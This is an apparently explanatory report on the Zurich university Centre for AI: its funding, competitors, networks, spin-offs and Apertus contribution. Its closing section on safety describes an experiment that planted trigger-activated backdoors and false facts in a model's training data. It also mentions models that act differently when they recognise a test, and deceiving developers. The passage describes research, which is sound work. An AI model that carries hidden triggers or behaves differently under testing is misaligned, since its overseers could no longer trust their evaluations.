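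The donors behind the endowed professorship for industrial AI pay for a post rather than a particular result. Rieter, a maker of spinning machinery based in Winterthur, and the Johann Jacob Rieter Foundation equally split funding of CHF 300,000 a year for six years, CHF 1.8 million in all. The professor has to lead a research group and teach in the bachelor's, master's and continuing education programmes. CHF 300,000 a year covers little more than a professor and perhaps one or two junior researchers, so the group needs other grants to grow. The BRIDGE project adds about CHF 209,000 a year.

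A few smaller sums come from inside the university. ZHAW's *News* includes an item on School of Engineering money for robot demonstrations and workshops.

### One group's projects in figures

In his October 2021 talk, Stadelmann showed a slide listing the language group's 25 completed projects and an amount for each. The amounts add up to CHF 8,980,500.

| Source of money | Projects | Listed sum (CHF) | Share | Share using the smaller sums |
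|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innosuisse or its predecessor, CTI | 13 | 6,297,500 | 70.1% | 71.2% |
| SNSF, in one case with a European programme | 3 | 2,100,000 | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| All others | 9 | 583,000 | 6.5% | 7.6% |

The last column is there because other slides in the same talk give smaller sums for three of the projects. Interscriber, which transcribes and summarises conversations, is listed at CHF 800,000 on one slide and CHF 420,000 on another. SCAI, which deals with contract analysis, is listed at CHF 910,000 and CHF 480,000. For both of these Innosuisse projects, the smaller sum is about 53 percent of the larger. This is close to the equal split then in force, so the larger sum probably includes the company's own costs. For LIHLITH, a European project on dialogue systems, the sums are CHF 680,000 and CHF 220,000, and the smaller may be ZHAW's part.

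If the other Innosuisse projects followed the same pattern, the companies spent nearly half of the CHF 6.3 million themselves, and that money never reached ZHAW. The total therefore overstates the group's income, perhaps by several million francs. Using the smaller sums for those three projects hardly changes the shares, so the shares are more reliable than the total, at least in this respect.

The "others" include internal projects, a grant from Amazon and a cross-border project with a university in Vorarlberg, Austria. The largest project that companies paid for without a funding agency was CHF 62,000, for software that writes headlines. Companies helped pay for most of the group's work, but nearly always together with Innosuisse.

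These are one group's projects, mostly from before the Centre opened. The Centre has since added robotics, an endowed chair and several EU and DIZH projects, so the shares may be quite different today. But Innosuisse's large role fits ZHAW's account of the Datalab, which gets most of its funding from the agency and some from the SNSF and the EU.

### What the money favours

Researchers who depend on Innosuisse have good reason to look for problems that a company will pay to have solved within three years, and to work in many industries at once. Stadelmann considers working across industries an advantage, because the technical questions are similar across fields and the partners don't compete with each other.

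Working with companies need not come at the expense of science. According to Innosuisse's *Projects by companies with researchers*, 62 percent of research partners publish their results in a peer-reviewed journal. This is the agency's own figure for its own programme, but the Centre's record also supports the point. Peng Yan, another of the doctoral students, has published on the monitoring of injection moulding, the subject of DISTRAL, and later on how a program can learn to predict the effects of its actions on an industrial process, which is one of the group's basic research questions.

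Doctorates are harder to fund through projects. Only 19 percent of Innosuisse's projects with companies lead to dissertations, and the projects last 6 to 36 months, which is shorter than most doctorates. Elezi was a doctoral student in Stadelmann's group for about three years, Amirian for six and Lukas Tuggener for eight. Stadelmann gives no reasons for the differences. A student who takes six years will probably need two or more grants in a row, and the second may be on a different subject.

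Long-term basic research is possible without a company's backing. In 2022 Stadelmann, Christoph von der Malsburg and Benjamin Grewe published a theory of how intelligence arises in the brain, and in 2026 related work from ZHAW made the cover of the journal *Neural Computation*. ZHAW does not say who paid for those years of work. A researcher without a professorship would find it difficult to do the same, because the grants that allow it are scarce. With success rates of 13 or 14 percent, applicants write about seven proposals for each one funded, and no project funding covers the time spent on the other six.

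ZHAW doesn't publish how many of the Centre's posts are permanent. The list of former members of Stadelmann's group suggests that many people stay for only a few years. For example, one postdoctoral researcher was there from 2020 to 2021 and one research assistant from 2022 to 2023. Some turnover is normal and even useful, since companies hire the people the Centre has trained, but staff who start a long project with a partner may leave before it ends. The endowed chair's funding is also temporary. If the six years began when Rupenyan's group started in September 2023, the donors' money runs out in the summer of 2029, soon after the BRIDGE grant ends.

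## Where the Centre stands in Swiss applied AI

The Centre has many competitors, considering Switzerland's size. A company that needs help with machine learning can also turn to two federal research universities, a national data science centre, several specialised institutes and the other universities of applied sciences.

### The institutions around it

ETH Zurich and EPFL, its sister university in Lausanne, work on AI at a much larger scale than the CAI. Together they run the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI), which develops large general-purpose models and draws on more than 70 professors, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The CAI, by comparison, has seven group heads. The ETH Board, which supervises both universities, has allocated CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028 to SNAI's research programme, the Swiss AI Initiative,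 an average of CHF 5 million a year before contributions from the two universities and outside funders.

The gap in computing power is probably wider still. The initiative began with 10 million hours of processor time for training AI models. That is about six weeks' use of the whole of Alps, the national supercomputer in Lugano, which has more than 10,000 AI processors.

The Swiss Data Science Center, also part of the ETH domain, does work closer to the Centre's. It helps research labs, hospitals, companies and public offices with every stage of a data project, from collecting data to running the finished system.

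IDSIA in Lugano and Idiap in Martigny are older and more specialised than the Centre. IDSIA is known for basic research on neural networks, and Idiap for speech processing and biometrics. IDSIA belongs to both a university of applied sciences and a full university, so it has an internal partner for doctorates, which the Centre lacks. Both institutes' research has overlapped with the Centre's. For example, Lukas Tuggener, who took his doctorate with Lugano, wrote several papers with Stadelmann and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was IDSIA's scientific director for many years.

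In September 2026, the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts (HSLU) and CSEM, a technology centre that develops sensors, chips and other devices for industry, advertised a joint professorship for robots that work with people, according to Netzwoche's *HSLU und CSEM bündeln Kompetenzen für Robotik und KI* (2026). Its subjects include industrial AI, mobile robots and healthcare robotics, which the Centre's two newest fields also cover. An earlier joint professorship, in sustainable energy, has grown into a unit with more than 90 staff and over 40 industrial partners. The new professorship will be a serious competitor to the Centre if it does even half as well.

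The University of Applied Sciences Northwestern Switzerland (FHNW) competes with the Centre in work on Swiss German. Its data science institute published *Swiss Parliaments Corpus Re-Imagined (SPC_R)* (2025), a corpus of 555 hours of Swiss German speech from Bernese parliamentary debates, paired with Standard German text. The licence allows commercial use, so a company could try the data before commissioning research.

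| Problem | Where to ask first |
|---|---|
| Training a very large model | ETH Zurich and EPFL, through SNAI |
| A long data project in a hospital, laboratory or public office | Swiss Data Science Center |
| A sensor or device with AI built in | CSEM |
| Biometric identification, or speech in general | Idiap |
| New learning methods, with time for a doctorate | ETH Zurich, EPFL or IDSIA |
| Swiss German speech | The CAI or FHNW |
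| A prototype for a smaller company within three years | The CAI, HSLU or FHNW |
| Preparing an AI system for assessment | The CAI, with CertX |

These are only starting points, because for most ordinary projects the right person matters more than the right institution, and people move between institutions. One of the Centre's former postdoctoral researchers now teaches in Lucerne, and a former doctoral student does research at HES-SO Valais-Wallis.

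### The networks that ZHAW helped to start

The Centre is more prominent in the networks than its size would suggest, largely because its founders set some of them up.

According to ZHAW, the Datalab started the Swiss Conference on Data Science more than a decade ago and has been its scientific partner ever since. ZHAW calls the event the country's most important conference for applied data science. In 2025 the Centre contributed two papers, and Stadelmann and his project coordinator, Hella Bolck, were among the scientific co-chairs (ZHAW, 2025). Because the Centre's own staff help run the conference, these papers are weak evidence of its scientific standing. The conference is more valuable to the Centre as a place to meet customers.

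The data innovation alliance, which connects companies with researchers, also began at ZHAW. The School of Engineering started it in 2016 as the Swiss Alliance for Data-Intensive Services, with ten universities, about 30 companies and federal support, according to ZHAW (2016). By 2021 it had 19 universities and 56 companies, and no newer count seems to be public. The alliance now hosts the data science conference and runs an "innovation booster" for AI, a programme for testing early ideas, according to its profile on the job site jobup.ch, *data innovation alliance*. The Faraday Institute in Cambridge names Stadelmann as a co-founder and calls the alliance Switzerland's largest innovation network, though this comes from a biography of the kind speakers usually supply themselves.

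Cieliebak started SwissText, the annual conference on language technology, in 2016. ZHAW organised or co-organised the first ten editions, according to *SwissText 2025* by SwissNLP, the Swiss association for the field. SwissNLP ran the 2026 conference with the University of Zurich, and more than 130 people came, according to the university's *Looking back at SwissText 2026* (2026). ZHAW was no longer an organiser, though the university thanked three SwissNLP members, including Cieliebak. SwissText has probably become a national conference, since it can now run without ZHAW, its founding institution.

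The Swiss office of CLAIRE, the European AI network, dates from 2020, with ZHAW digital as host and Ricardo Chavarriaga as head. CLAIRE lists 19 Swiss research members, including six from ZHAW as well as IDSIA, Idiap and groups at EPFL and FHNW. The latest dated event on the office's page was in November 2021, so it is unclear whether the office is still active, which is worth checking before trying to reach European partners through it.

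### What the Centre contributed to the Swiss language model

In September 2025 the Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus, an open language model in two sizes. Anyone may use the model and inspect its training data and code. ZHAW had announced that summer, in *CAI contributes to Swiss Open LLM release*, that the Centre was "involved in the development". The Centre did contribute, but its contribution was small.

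The technical report *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists one contributor from ZHAW, Jan Deriu of the Centre's language group. It lists three from HES-SO Valais-Wallis, another university of applied sciences, and one from Lucerne. Deriu is among 25 people credited with work on the pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a model first learns, but he is not one of the two marked as key contributors in that area.

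According to ZHAW, Deriu helped collect high-quality Swiss texts and make sure that they complied with privacy law, copyright and the wishes of website owners. Only four sources met the project's conditions: Swiss websites, court decisions, parliamentary proceedings and texts in Romansh. The team left this collection out of pretraining for the 2025 models, to keep the process "as neutral as possible", and published it for people who want to adapt the models later. This is the only contribution by Deriu that ZHAW describes, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues don't break the work down by person, so he may have done more.

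Cieliebak, Stadelmann and Alisa Rupenyan of the Centre, along with Kurt Stockinger of InIT, were among the more than 75 professors who joined the Swiss AI Initiative at its launch, according to ZHAW's *Successful launch of the “Swiss AI Initiative”*. The four joined to work on subjects such as health, robotics and education. The initiative also supported the self-attention paper that Pascal Sager wrote with colleagues in Zurich. They found symmetries inside language models that might one day make training cheaper.

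The Canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents, and the Basel news outlet Bajour searches years of parliamentary transcripts with a tool built on it, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*. Version 1.5, released in 2026, also handles images and sound. EPFL credits itself, ETH Zurich and the supercomputing centre with the release, and mentions partner institutions without naming them individually.

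### Two spin-offs

ZHAW's *Partnerships* mentions "several spin-offs" from the Centre. AlpineAI and RWAI are the best documented.

Stadelmann founded the first, AlpineAI, with five others, including Benjamin Grewe, the Zurich professor who co-supervises his doctoral students, and the entrepreneur Pascal Kaufmann. Its product, SwissGPT, lets companies use language models on confidential documents. According to ZHAW, in the first phase it gave them protected access to models such as ChatGPT and removed identifying details from their requests. ZHAW hoped it would lead to a "completely Swiss offering". ZHAW's *A historic collaboration* reported that SwissGPT used Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi, when it launched in August 2023.

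The company now sells a platform to regulated industries and helps them use it. It runs open-source models exclusively in Swiss data centres, according to its own description in swiss made software's *alpineai ag*. This is a sensible business, but AlpineAI mainly adds security and integration rather than a model of its own. Its progress is hard to measure. In an interview with the IT company ti&m, AlpineAI reported that more than 600 companies had contacted it about SwissGPT, but there is no comparable figure for paying customers.

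RWAI, short for Real World Artificial Intelligence, sells a narrower product called TicketPilot, which sorts the requests that reach a company's software support team, recognises related incidents and suggests solutions based on earlier cases. Lukas Tuggener and Simon Spalinger founded the company in August 2024. According to ZHAW, it has since raised CHF 1.5 million to develop the product, enter new markets and hire staff. The announcement does not include investors' names or sales figures. The sum would pay a small team for a year or two, and it shows that someone outside the company thought the product worth backing.

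Tuggener's published research at the Centre was largely on reading sheet music and designing neural networks. TicketPilot does something quite different, so the Centre probably contributed a trained researcher to RWAI more than a research result.

Both companies have shared people with the Centre. Stadelmann directs the Centre and sits on AlpineAI's board, and ZHAW reported at the launch that other Centre researchers were advising the company and working on its product. Tuggener founded RWAI some months before his postdoctoral position at the Centre ended in 2025. Such overlaps are common and often intended, because a spin-off needs the people who know the technology. ZHAW does not explain in its announcements how it handles the conflict of interest. A company that wants neutral advice on buying a chatbot should ask who will give it and whether that person has a stake in AlpineAI.

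### How strong is the Centre?

The Centre's best results are its grants, especially its four DIZH projects and Rupenyan's BRIDGE grant. Outside experts judge such applications against those from research universities. The SNSF lists its grants in a searchable public database, so anyone can check them.

The Centre does less well on papers at leading conferences. The self-attention paper appeared at ICML 2025, and ZHAW also reports a paper by a Centre member at NeurIPS, both among the main machine learning conferences. One older ZHAW headline reads "First Time Ever: Two papers at most important NLP conference accepted!" Large groups at ETH Zurich or EPFL would be unlikely to announce two papers that way. This is a respectable record for a centre that depends on short projects with companies, but a doctoral student who mainly wants to publish at such conferences would do better elsewhere. Readers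 can repeat this check by searching the conference proceedings for authors from ZHAW and counting how many of the papers they led.

Industrial use is the hardest to verify. Stadelmann reports that his group's system for dividing newspaper pages into articles beat a commercial product by a large margin and needed about a hundredth of the computation. That is an impressive research result, but a buyer would still want to know who uses the system today. CertX's assessment service is a clearer case, because the company sells it. For comparison, EPFL researchers worked with the Swiss Federal Railways to build a model that cuts large errors in next-day forecasts of the rail network's electricity demand by up to 80 percent. The Centre seldom publishes figures of this kind. A prospective partner could ask it to name two customers who still use what it delivered two years after the project ended.

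The Centre also supplies Swiss employers with staff. Former members of Stadelmann's group work at companies including the bank Julius Bär, the retailer Migros and an AXA insurance venture, though one went to Huawei's research lab. A large share of graduates from the ETH AI Center move to big technology companies, its head Andreas Krause told the *NZZ*, as reported in Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026). A mid-sized Swiss company may therefore find it easier to hire from the Centre than from the ETH AI Center, though one group's alumni list is a small sample.

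The Centre describes itself as a recognised competence centre for AI for the whole of Switzerland. Outside evidence supports part of this. Its researchers started or helped to start national networks, and it has worked with companies well beyond Zurich, such as CertX in Fribourg. But the Canton of Zurich gave the job of helping small and medium-sized companies adopt AI to the Swiss Data Science Center (SDSC), according to the SDSC's *Canton Zurich and SDSC launch AI innovation program for SMEs* (2025). The canton's *AI innovation program for SMEs* reports that the two continued the programme with a new edition from September 2026. The canton may have had good reasons unrelated to the Centre's quality, but its choice fits poorly with the idea of a national reference point, because these companies are the Centre's natural customers in its home canton. It would be safer to describe the Centre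 as a well-known applied research centre with national contacts.

### Its work on AI safety

Most of the Centre's safety research concerns whether a particular system works reliably and fairly in use. The largest example is certAInty. An earlier one deals with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make a model misclassify it although a person sees nothing wrong. Stadelmann's group found that these changes leave traces in the network's internal responses, and detected them by measuring local disorder in those responses. In another study, the group found that hiding gender or skin colour from a face recognition system did not make it less biased, although leaving out sensitive data is often the first remedy people suggest.

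None of the Centre's published projects appears to address severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with building weapons, deception of developers or loss of human control. Some of its methods could be useful for studying these risks, since assessing any model requires clear objectives and repeatable tests. But the certAInty team did not design its tests for a general-purpose model that might behave differently when it recognises a test.

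Other Swiss researchers have come closer to these questions. Hernández-Cano and colleagues on the Apertus team planted a few harmless "poisoned" examples in the model's training data. Some contained false facts about Pokémon, and others taught the model to answer English questions in German whenever a certain string of characters appeared. The team wanted to find out whether such hidden behaviour survives the later training meant to make a model well behaved. They could do this because they controlled the training of a large model from the beginning, which the Centre has never done on that scale. Much other research on severe risks needs only access to existing models, so the Centre could take it up if it found a funder, though few of its industrial partners have a reason to pay for it.
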